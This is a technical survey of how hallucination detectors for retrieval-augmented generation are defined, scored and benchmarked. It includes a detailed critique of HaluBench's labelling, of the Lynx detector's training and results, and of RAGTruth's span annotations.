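# Detecting unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented generation: benchmarks, transfer between datasets and the limits of safe/unsafe labels

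## What does it mean for an answer to be supported by retrieved evidence?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as a way to combine what a model learned in training with an external store of text. RAG lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data, such as a company's contracts or last week's news.

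An answer is supported if every claim in it follows from the retrieved passages, which are called the context or the evidence. An answer can be unsupported because the model misrepresents the context or fills a gap in it with information from its training. A detector, or verifier, is a program that takes the question, the context and the answer and returns a verdict on whether the context supports the answer. Some researchers label supported answers "safe" and unsupported answers "unsafe", regardless of whether the answers are harmful.

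Suppose someone asks when the Forth Bridge opened and who designed it, and the search returns two passages:

> Passage 1. The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh. It opened in March 1890.
>
> Passage 2. The engineers John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge.

Here are four answers that a model might give.

| | Answer | Relation to the passages | True in the world? |
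|---|---|---|---|
| A | It opened in 1890, and Fowler and Baker designed it. | Supported | Yes |
| B | It opened in 1910, and Fowler and Baker designed it. | Contradicted | No |
| C | It opened in 1890, Fowler and Baker designed it, and Queen Victoria performed the opening. | Partly absent | No |
| D | It opened in 1890, Fowler and Baker designed it, and the Prince of Wales performed the opening. | Partly absent | Yes |

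Answer B is unsupported because of one date. Answers C and D each add a detail that neither passage mentions, one true and the other false. Someone who has only the passages must treat C and D alike, because telling which detail is true requires another source, such as an encyclopedia.

Answer A needs both passages. Without Passage 2 it would be unsupported, although it would still be true and Passage 1 would still be relevant. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes this as the gap between relevance and sufficiency, and treats support as a property of the whole set of passages rather than of any single one.

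### Support and factual correctness

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two criteria into formulas. They had in mind question-answering datasets with short reference answers, but the formulas carry over if the context takes the place of the reference. Let *a* be an answer, *c* a claim in it and *R* the reference. Write *R* ⊨ *c* if *R* gives sufficient evidence for *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* if *R* contradicts *c*. In slightly simplified notation:

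unsupported(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains a claim *c* with *R* ⊭ *c*, and 0 otherwise.

incorrect(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains a claim *c* with *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or a specific factual claim *c* that is false, and 0 otherwise.

The first condition is easier to meet, since *R* can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Answer A passes both tests, B and C fail both, and D fails only the first because it is unsupported but not incorrect. Under either formula, one bad claim makes the whole answer fail, so a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one.

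An answer can also be supported but false. If Passage 1 had a misprint and gave the year as 1980, "it opened in 1980" would be such an answer. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the reverse, in which a passage states that water has a smell and the sentence "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination even though it is true. Such cases show a limit of the second formula, whose first clause treats any contradiction of *R* as an error. That is reasonable when *R* is a vetted answer key, but not when it is whatever a search engine returned. For RAG, factual correctness has to mean truth in the world, whatever the context contains.

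Whether an answer is supported by the retrieved documents is a better-defined question than whether it is true. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) judges a text only against its source, because judgments about the real world depend on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever makes them. It also excludes opinions and small talk, which it does not count as factual claims. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark HaluBench, gives a more practical reason to check for support: a user's own documents may conflict with outside sources, and the user normally wants the answer that is in the documents.

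The drawback is that answer D fails, though it is arguably the best of the four. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defends additions of that kind in summaries as long as they are true, but its own data offer little support for that position. Three annotators checked each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, some by journalists and most by machines, and found unsupported material in more than 70% of them. Information from outside the article was wrong over 90% of the time, and at that rate a claim's absence from the article is a good warning sign that it is false.

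But those systems date from 2020, and even among them the models with the most pretraining added the largest proportion of true material. In the newer sample from Bao and colleagues, annotators found that 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no fault worse than a "benign" one, meaning unsupported by the passage but acceptable to a reader who knows the subject. The sample consists of cases on which detectors disagreed, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Still, a strict support test will probably fail correct answers more often when the model is better informed. The choice of criterion also affects automatic labelling. Valjakka and colleagues found that a language model judged the same answers differently when its prompt described a different criterion.

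### Conflicting names

Researchers usually discuss unsupported answers under the heading of "hallucination", a word with no agreed meaning. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. They propose that researchers specify, for every evaluation, what counts as the source of truth and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Their definition covers only false claims. If the chosen source neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, the claim is labelled "unknown" and is not automatically a hallucination, whereas it would fail a support test.

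The usual subdivision into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations adds to the confusion because papers define the terms differently. In the most common usage, set out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), intrinsic content contradicts the source, and extrinsic content can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows this usage. Ravi and colleagues instead call any departure from the context intrinsic and any conflict with factual reality extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Bao and colleagues reserve the term for content that is both unsupported and untrue.

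Answer D, which mentions the Prince of Wales, is therefore extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definitions, intrinsic by Ravi and colleagues', and neither by Bao and colleagues'. From here on, this report uses "contradiction", "absence" and "falsehood" instead of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

The terms for supported answers also vary. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable" to identified sources, which means roughly that the sources support it. Honovich and colleagues use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms for supported by the source, so answer D would not be "factual" in their sense.

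### Natural language inference

Checking an answer against a passage closely resembles an older task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a program decides how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The relation is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the premise does not show whether the hypothesis is true. When the premise is the retrieved context and the hypothesis is a claim from the answer, these relations correspond to the claim being supported by the context, contradicted by it or absent from it.

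*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, which first made it practical to train neural networks on the task. Workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph itself, and were asked to write three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample captions were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch.

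The workers were allowed to use what they knew about the world, and even the first of those captions requires knowing that dogs are animals. Entailment in this sense is what a sensible reader would accept, which is a looser standard than logical proof and has no exact boundary. Whether an answer that adds up two figures from a table counts as supported depends on how much of their own knowledge and reasoning a sensible reader may use.

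People do not always agree on these labels either. When four more workers judged each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three of the five labels matched for 98% of the pairs, but all five matched for only 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral, the relation that corresponds to absence. Its Fleiss's kappa was 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The premises in these pairs averaged about 14 words, while the contexts in the RAG benchmark of Chen and colleagues average 9,300 characters.

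Whether an answer contradicts a passage or is just not supported by it can also depend on what each text refers to. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. The same problem arises in RAG whenever a passage and an answer might concern different companies, patients or financial years.

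Many evaluations merge contradiction and neutral into one class, "not entailed". Bowman and colleagues did so to test programs built for two classes. Honovich and colleagues did so to bring 11 datasets into one format, arguing that two classes make results comparable across tasks and suit the practical use of filtering out bad text. After the merger, a program that labels every pair "not entailed" is right on 66% of the pairs, because the three original labels are about equally common.

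### Scoring a detector

Imagine 100 answers, 50 of them unsupported. A detector flags 40 of the 100 as unsupported and passes the rest.

| | Actually unsupported | Actually supported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives, *tp*) | 10 (false positives, *fp*) |
| Passed | 20 (false negatives, *fn*) | 40 (true negatives, *tn*) |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (*tp* + *tn*)/100, here 0.70. Precision is the share of flags that are right, *tp*/(*tp* + *fp*) = 30/40 = 0.75. Recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector catches, *tp*/(*tp* + *fn*) = 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the last two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in terms of the counts:

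F1 = 2*tp* / (2*tp* + *fp* + *fn*)

For the table this gives 60/90, or 0.67. This is the unsafe-F1, because unsupported answers are the target class. It leaves out true negatives, which here are the 40 supported answers that the detector correctly accepted. Making supported answers the target class gives a safe-F1 of 80/110, or 0.73. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes, here 0.70.

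Most detectors first produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the answer is unsupported, and flag the answer if the score is at or above a threshold, such as 0.5. A lower threshold catches more unsupported answers but raises more false alarms, so every figure so far depends on the threshold as well as the detector.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of supported answers that the detector wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The detector in the table is at the point where recall is 0.60 and the false positive rate is 0.20. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random unsupported answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random supported one. If two unsupported answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two supported ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsupported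 answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that supported answers tend to get higher suspicion scores than unsupported ones.

AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can rank a new set of documents well and still flag nearly all of them, or none, at the threshold that worked on the old set.

Calibration is separate from how well a detector distinguishes supported answers from unsupported ones. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a 0.8 probability of being unsupported really are unsupported. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Halving every score would make a calibrated detector miscalibrated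 without changing its AUROC. A detector that gives every answer the same score, equal to the overall share of unsupported answers, is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which answers are unsupported.

Calibration alone also doesn't determine the best threshold. Lipton and colleagues prove that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 achievable on that batch of examples. If the highest achievable F1 is 0.8, the threshold should be 0.4; on a harder batch where it is 0.5, the threshold should be 0.25. A threshold tuned for F1 on one dataset can therefore be wrong for another, even when the scores are calibrated on both.

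### What flagging everything scores

Now take a detector that ignores its input and flags every answer. Let *p* be the share of unsupported answers among *n*. All *pn* of them are true positives, the other (1 − *p*)*n* answers are false positives, and there are no false negatives. So

unsafe-F1 = 2*pn* / (2*pn* + (1 − *p*)*n*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.67, exactly what the detector in the table achieved with real work. Other measures tell the two apart.

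| | Detector in the table | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe-F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Flagging every answer also gives the highest expected unsafe-F1 that random guessing can achieve. If a share *p* of the answers is unsafe and a detector flags a random share *q*, its expected unsafe-F1 is 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*) (rearranged from an expression in Lipton and colleagues), which increases with *q*. At *p* = 0.5, a coin flip scores 0.50, while flagging everything scores 0.67.

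Flagging every answer as unsupported gives a baseline unsafe-F1 that depends on the share of hallucinated answers, which can vary within one benchmark. HaluBench includes 900 answers from an earlier dataset, RAGTruth, of which 160 are hallucinated, and flagging all 900 scores 0.30. In another part of HaluBench, half the answers are hallucinated, and flagging every answer scores 0.67. An unsafe-F1 such as the 0.33 that Qiu and colleagues report for their verifier on HaluBench therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the share of unsupported answers in the sample.

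A detector can score below the baseline even if it has learned to identify some unsupported answers. One that flags only 10 of the 50 unsupported answers, and no supported ones, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2. Its unsafe-F1 is 0.33, half the score for flagging every answer.

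## How does HaluBench decide that an answer is hallucinated?

HaluBench is a set of about 15,000 items for testing detectors of unsupported answers. Ravi and colleagues released it in July 2024 together with Lynx, a language model they had trained as such a detector. Each item has a question, a context, an answer and a label, which is PASS if the answer is faithful to the context and FAIL if it is hallucinated. Their paper defines hallucination, but most labels are based on where the answer came from rather than on checking each item against that definition. Reference answers from older datasets are labelled PASS, and answers deliberately made wrong using a language model are labelled FAIL.

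### The definition

HaluBench counts a model's answer *P*(*x*) to a question *x* as hallucinated if the retrieved context *C*(*x*) does not support *P*(*x*), read as a reply to *x*. The answer has to be read with its question because many answers are fragments. For example, "1890" makes a claim only when read together with "When did the Forth Bridge open?" *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) kept only the HaluBench answers with at least three tokens (words or parts of words), which removed more than a third of the items and left 9,616.

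The definition doesn't depend on whether the context is relevant to the question. If a search for the Forth Bridge returns a page about the Tay Bridge, and the model accurately repeats information from that page, the answer isn't counted as hallucinated. A wrong answer also passes if it is consistent with the context, such as a misprinted date copied from a document. Ravi and colleagues regard bad retrieval and bad documents as faults in other parts of the system, which a hallucination detector of this kind isn't meant to catch.

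The HaluBench paper moves between two different standards, "supported by" and "consistent with". Answer D, which mentions the Prince of Wales, is consistent with the passages but not supported by them. The instructions given to every language model tested as a detector are clearer. The answer must not "offer new information beyond the context" or "contradict information provided" there, and breaking either rule means FAIL. Answers B, C and D would therefore all get the same label, and someone who saw only that label could not tell a wrong date from a true detail that the passages omit.

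### The six sources

HaluBench combines items from six datasets. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, give the number of hallucinated answers in each.

| Source | Contexts | Items | FAIL | Origin of the FAIL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Wikipedia text | 10,000 | 5,010 | A model told to hallucinate |
| FinanceBench | Financial documents, including tables | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edits |
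| DROP | Paragraphs that call for counting or comparison | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edits |
| COVID-QA | Scientific articles on COVID-19 | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edits |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o edits |
| RAGTruth | Passages given to several language models | 900 | 160 | Models answering normally |
| Total | | 14,900 | 7,170 | |

Ravi and colleagues round HaluBench's size to 15,000 items, while Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, give the exact figure of 14,900. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti (2025), in *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, count 13,867 and don't explain the difference. They state that the RAGTruth part has no FAIL items, but removing the 160 that are in the full dataset would still leave 14,740 items, so they probably used a copy that was filtered in another way. *How to Choose a Threshold for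 an Evaluation Metric* started with 9,616 items but kept only 7,703, because two scoring tools returned no number for the rest. Scores reported on HaluBench can therefore come from quite different sets of items.

The RAGTruth part of HaluBench appears to be one third of the RAGTruth test split. According to *RAGScope*, the full split has 900 answers for each of three tasks, and 17.8% of the question-answering answers are hallucinated, which matches 160 out of 900. Each context has six answers, so the 900 answers come from only 150 contexts.

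HaluEval supplies two thirds of the items in HaluBench. *HaluEval* (2023) generated its hallucinated answers automatically, including 10,000 for question answering alone. Answers from this process and the GPT-4o edits make up all but 160 of the 7,170 FAIL answers in HaluBench. Those 160, about 2%, are organic, meaning that a model produced them when simply asked to answer the question. The rest are induced, meaning that they were deliberately created as hallucinations.

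Outside RAGTruth, HaluBench's PASS answers are reference answers from the source datasets, whereas in a working RAG system a model writes both the good and the bad answers. Some later descriptions of HaluBench do not fit most of its items. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* describes it as real-world prompts and responses from language models, and Mala and colleagues say its labels come from comparing a model's answers with the ground truth.

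If the two classes have different origins, a detector may be able to tell them apart without checking the evidence. *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, by Nomic and Patronus AI (the developer of Lynx), maps every answer by meaning, ignoring the question and the context, and colours it by label. In the HaluEval part, answers with the same label cluster together, so a classifier could do well there from the answers alone.

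The map shows no such clusters in the parts that Patronus AI built. This is only weak evidence that those parts have no shortcut, because changing one figure or adding "not" would hardly move an answer on this kind of map, even if the edits leave some other trace. The known shortcut, however, is in the largest part of the benchmark.

### Turning correct answers into hallucinations

FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA came with correct reference answers but no hallucinated ones. Ravi and colleagues sampled 500 items from each dataset and kept the reference answers as PASS examples. They then sampled another 500 from each, gave GPT-4o the question, reference answer and evidence, and asked it how to change the answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". The new answer had to look valid, but anyone who inspected the evidence had to be able to see that it was false.

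In their notation, *q* is the question, *c* the context, *x* the answer and *y* the label, which can be taken as 0 for a faithful answer and 1 for a hallucinated one. If x̃ is the edited answer, the edited dataset is

*D*′ = {(*q*, *c*, x̃, 1 − *y*) | (*q*, *c*, *x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}

The edited answer's label depends only on the original answer's label, so it flips to FAIL even if the context still supports the answer GPT-4o produces. The rule also works only if the original answer was faithful, because editing a hallucinated answer would not normally make it faithful.

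The edits can be very small. One FinanceBench question is about PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover ratio for 2018, which is revenue divided by the average value of its property, plant and equipment. The hallucinated answer is "3.7%". Revenue was $64,661 million, so a ratio of 3.7 would imply average fixed assets of about $17.5 billion, while 3.7% would imply about $1.75 trillion. Probably the number is right and only the percent sign was added, an error that a strict reader would fail but a forgiving one might not notice.

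Under the instructions for detectors, the question does not count as background information. This is awkward in the same example, because a detector needs the formula for the ratio to check the answer, and that formula is in the question.

Ravi and colleagues had expert annotators check 50 items from each of the four datasets to see whether the edits had worked. Agreement with the assigned labels was 0.92 for DROP, 0.90 for FinanceBench and 0.96 for each of the medical sources. Overall, the annotators agreed with 187 of the 200 labels, which Ravi and colleagues report as 0.94. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 0.89 to 0.96.

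The annotators also saw the reasoning provided for each example, which may have made them more likely to agree. The check did not include HaluEval or RAGTruth, which together account for nearly three quarters of the items.

For FinanceBench, the authors went further and labelled every item by hand, using those labels as the ground truth. Yet the published counts are exactly 500 PASS and 500 FAIL. If about one label in ten was wrong, as the sample of 50 suggests, the same number of labels would have had to change from PASS to FAIL as from FAIL to PASS to leave that split. That is possible, but the released data may instead still contain some of the original labels.

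### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

HaluBench defines hallucinations as unsupported answers, but GPT-4o was asked to write wrong ones. Often this makes no difference. One DROP item contains a report of an American football game between the St. Louis Rams and the Kansas City Chiefs, and the question is which team scored the longest field goal. The answer "Rams" appears in the paper as an example of a hallucination.

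A detector has to find the two field goals in the report, a 42-yard kick by Lawrence Tynes and a 41-yard kick by the Rams' Jeff Wilkins. The report doesn't name Tynes's team, but it mentions his kick in a sentence about how "things got worse for the Rams", so a reader can infer that he played for the Chiefs. Tynes's kick was longer, so the correct answer is the Chiefs. As an answer to the question, "Rams" means that the Rams scored the longest field goal, which the report contradicts. The answer is wrong and unsupported, so FAIL is the right label by either standard.

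Suppose GPT-4o had written "The Rams kicked a 41-yard field goal." This is a misleading reply to the question, and an editor told to produce a subtly wrong answer might well offer it, but the report supports the statement. Under the definition, an answer that is wrong but consistent with the context should pass, whereas the automatic flip would label it FAIL. The problem is harder to notice with one-word answers because the rest of their claim comes from the question.

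The gold answers raise the opposite problem. HaluBench labels them PASS because they are correct, but a correct answer is still unsupported if the context leaves out something it depends on. PepsiCo's ratio depends on its revenue, which is in the income statement, and the value of its property and equipment, which would normally be in the balance sheet. If a context contained only the income statement, a detector that followed the definition would fail both the correct ratio and the edited one, and HaluBench would count its verdict on the correct ratio as an error.

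The editing method also does little to test the rule against new information in these four sources, and better checking would not fix this. GPT-4o had to write answers that the evidence would show to be false, so nearly all its edits should be contradictions. Nothing in that task called for an answer like Answer D, which is true but goes beyond the passages. A detector could therefore regularly accept unsupported additions that it rated as true and lose few points.

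The difference between support and factual correctness seems to matter in ordinary question answering. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human judgments of factual correctness on 900 answers. The labelling methods closest to a strict support test erred mainly by marking answers as hallucinated when the human annotators had not. Where such answers are common, a detector has to follow either support or correctness, and most of HaluBench does little to show which one it follows.

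One entry in the paper's table of hallucinated examples looks clearly mislabeled. The question, from COVID-QA, is what kind of test can diagnose COVID-19, and the answer is "rRT-PCR test". According to the quoted context, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed an rRT-PCR test to diagnose COVID-19, so the answer is correct and fully supported.

Either an unedited PASS answer got into the table by accident, or GPT-4o's edit left the answer correct and the label was flipped anyway. In the text, Ravi and colleagues describe only the DROP and FinanceBench entries as edited answers, which slightly favours the first explanation. If that is right, the error is in the paper and the dataset's own label may be correct. If the second is right, the entry is an example of the failure that the formula allows.

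### Training Lynx

Ravi and colleagues built Lynx from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on 2,400 examples, 600 each from RAGTruth, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA, and set aside 800 more for validation. They edited half of the training examples from each source into hallucinations, using the same method as in the benchmark.

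GPT-4o also wrote a justification for each label. For an edited answer, it received the gold answer and a note of what had changed, and had to explain why the edited answer was unfaithful without mentioning either. For an original answer, it had to explain why the answer was faithful. Lynx was trained to produce this reasoning followed by a verdict of PASS or FAIL. GPT-4o wrote each justification to support a label it had been given, so where a label was wrong, Lynx was trained on an argument for the wrong verdict.

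The table gives the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version, in per cent, next to the Llama model it started from and GPT-4o.

| Source | Training data from this source? | Llama 3 70B | Lynx 70B | Change | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Yes | 69.4 | 86.4 | +17.0 | 84.3 |
| COVID-QA | Yes | 85.0 | 97.5 | +12.5 | 95.0 |
| FinanceBench | No | 72.7 | 81.4 | +8.7 | 85.3 |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 82.6 | 90.4 | +7.8 | 82.1 |
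| HaluEval | No | 87.0 | 88.4 | +1.4 | 87.9 |
| RAGTruth | Yes | 83.8 | 80.2 | −3.6 | 84.3 |

Training substantially improved Lynx's results on only the four sources whose FAIL answers are GPT-4o edits. Lynx had not trained on documents from one of these, FinanceBench, so the gain there shows that some of what it learned carried over to new subject matter. But GPT-4o produced these errors with the same prompt it used for the training examples, so the result doesn't show that Lynx would recognise other kinds of error in financial documents. On HaluEval, where both the documents and the method of producing errors were new to Lynx, training added only 1.4 points.

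RAGTruth is the only source with organic hallucinations, and Lynx got worse on it even though a quarter of its training examples came from that dataset. Half of the training examples were also edited answers, so Lynx may have learned to look for a small, deliberate change to a correct answer, which is not the usual kind of error when a model is trying to answer.

In Ravi and colleagues' results, GPT-4o did better than Lynx on FinanceBench and RAGTruth, which contradicts their statement that Lynx had the highest accuracy on every task.

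Lynx's developers noticed the drop in accuracy on RAGTruth and tried to improve it by adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data. Accuracy on RAGTruth rose to 85.8%. It fell slightly on four other sources, most on PubMedQA, from 90.4% to 88.8%, and rose slightly on HaluEval. The original training data were therefore at least part of the problem. However, this fix required labelled examples from RAGTruth itself, and someone deploying a detector on new documents may not have labelled examples from that source.

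### Answering PASS every time

A program that always answers PASS is right on 740 of the 900 RAGTruth items, an accuracy of 82.2%. Lynx scored below this baseline, at 80.2%. The original Llama model beat it by less than two points, and GPT-4o beat it by about two. Always answering PASS scores exactly 50% on the four edited sources and 49.9% on HaluEval. An accuracy of 80% is therefore a good result on DROP but a poor one on RAGTruth.

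Accuracy is also a bad way to compare detectors on RAGTruth, because it treats an always-PASS program as respectable although it never catches anything. Newer results from Liu, Yang and colleagues show how much accuracy can conceal. They report accuracy and macro-recall, which is the average of the recall on the two classes. Those two figures are enough to recover the number of hallucinated answers a detector caught, *t*, and the number of supported answers it passed, *s*:

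*t* + *s* = 900 × accuracy

*t*/160 + *s*/740 = 2 × macro-recall

Version 1.1 of the 8-billion-parameter Lynx had an accuracy of 0.8111 and a macro-recall of 0.5888. These values give *t* = 39 and *s* = 691, so it caught 39 of the 160 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 49 supported ones. The same calculation works for the other detectors. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are OpenAI models from 2025, and HHEM is a small, 110-million-parameter detector from Vectara.

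| Detector on RAGTruth | Hallucinations caught (of 160) | False alarms (of 740) | Accuracy | Unsafe-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS every time | 0 | 0 | 82.2% | 0.00 |
| FAIL every time | 160 | 740 | 17.8% | 0.30 |
| Lynx 8B | 39 | 49 | 81.1% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 70 | 80.2% | 0.37 |
| o4-mini | 123 | 147 | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| HHEM | 83 | 53 | 85.6% | 0.56 |

Lynx 8B missed three quarters of the organic hallucinations, and its unsafe-F1 was barely higher than it would have been if it had flagged every answer. These figures are consistent with the suggestion that training on edits did little to prepare it for natural errors. They don't prove it, because GPT-4.1 had no such training and did only slightly better.

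Apart from the two fixed rules, o4-mini was the least accurate detector in the table, but it caught more than three times as many hallucinations as Lynx. Someone who has to catch unsupported answers and can review some false alarms would choose o4-mini over Lynx, even though Lynx had higher accuracy.

HHEM had the highest accuracy here, but it scored only 50.6% on FinanceBench, about the same as random guessing. A detector's accuracy on one source can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, even within the same benchmark.

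### The overall score

The most widely quoted results from the 2024 paper are Lynx's 87.4% on HaluBench and GPT-4o's 86.5%. Each is an unweighted mean of six accuracies. For Lynx,

(88.4 + 80.2 + 81.4 + 86.4 + 97.5 + 90.4) / 6 = 87.4

In Lynx's 87.4% average, the 900 RAGTruth answers together count as much as the 10,000 from HaluEval, so the figure is not the share of the benchmark's items that Lynx judged correctly. Weighting the datasets this way is defensible because HaluEval would otherwise dominate the average, and its labels are partly predictable from the answers alone.

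Weighting each source by its number of items gives 88.0% for Lynx, 87.4% for GPT-4o and 84.2% for the original Llama model. Training then adds 3.8 points rather than 7.3, because two thirds of the items come from the source where Lynx improved by only 1.4 points.

Lynx leads GPT-4o by 0.9 points on the unweighted mean. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The result does support the more modest conclusion, useful in 2024, that an open model trained on a few thousand examples could match the best proprietary model on this test.

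There is probably a copying error in the rows for two of the other models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, a larger and a smaller model from Anthropic. They have identical scores on DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA, which is very unlikely given how much their scores differ on FinanceBench and HaluEval. Their overall scores are also about 4 and 9 points below the means of their six accuracies.

*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls Lynx the leading open-source detector and cites its 2024 score of 87.4% as accuracy on 15,000 samples. It lists this figure alongside its own AUROC, a different metric, measured on only 200 samples.

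By then, newer general models had overtaken Lynx on part of the benchmark. In the tests by Liu, Yang and colleagues, o4-mini scored 88.9% on FinanceBench, where the 70-billion-parameter Lynx had scored 81.4%. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 83.0% when it reasoned before answering and 58.0% when it didn't. But the 8-billion-parameter Lynx still had the highest macro-F1 of all the models tested on HaluEval, COVID-QA and PubMedQA.

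Patronus AI later developed Lynx 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on longer contexts. The company's *Lynx 2.0 Guide* reports accuracy on HaluBench 3.4% higher than version 1.1 and lists eight types of hallucination that the model detects, including calculation errors and confusion over what a pronoun refers to. Patronus AI has since retired Lynx as a product, but Ravi and colleagues' paper introducing it remains public.

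## How do other benchmarks label unsupported answers?

Most labels in HaluBench depend on where an answer came from. Other benchmarks label individual words, sentences or claims, and several distinguish content that contradicts the source text from content that is absent from it. Researchers have to collapse these labels into two classes (binarisation) to score a detector that returns only PASS or FAIL. As a result, "hallucinated" can mean different things in two datasets, or even in two studies of the same dataset.

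### Highlighting the unsupported words

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the source of 900 answers in HaluBench, has human labels for individual words. It contains 17,790 answers from six language models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles and described restaurants and bars from structured data. Annotators highlighted each stretch of words, or span, that the source did not support and assigned it one of four types.

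| Type | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | The team airlifted them there |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

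"Conflict" means that the answer contradicts the source, and "baseless information" means that the source doesn't contain the claim. The distinction between evident and subtle is less clear. One example of subtle baseless information is the claim that a restaurant's happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm, when the source only praises the happy hour. Those invented hours seem at least as serious as the invented delivery service. The onion example shows how strict the standard is, since "cooked onions" would probably count as entailment in natural language inference.

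Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and answers on which they differed considerably received a third review. Their labels were consistent for 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans, the specific words marked as faulty.

The usual way to reduce these labels to two classes is to count an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one labelled span of any type. By that rule, 43.1% of the answers are hallucinated, ranging from about 29% in question answering to 69% in the descriptions of businesses.

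Because some of their labeling decisions were debatable, Niu and colleagues added two flags that let other researchers decide differently. The first, "implicit_true", marks details that the source doesn't mention but that may be true, like the Prince of Wales in Answer D. They counted these as hallucinations because models often get such details wrong and, in RAG systems, are usually instructed to stay within the source. The flag applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 spans, and to 29% of the spans in question answering.

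The second flag, "due_to_null", concerns missing values in the business data. If the Wi-Fi field is empty, the bar may or may not have Wi-Fi, but models often wrote that it had none. Annotators marked such statements as evident baseless information. They account for 59% of GPT-4's spans in this task and 13% to 20% of the other models' spans, so the decision to mark them affects how GPT-4 compares with the other models. The two flags together cover up to a quarter of all spans in RAGTruth.

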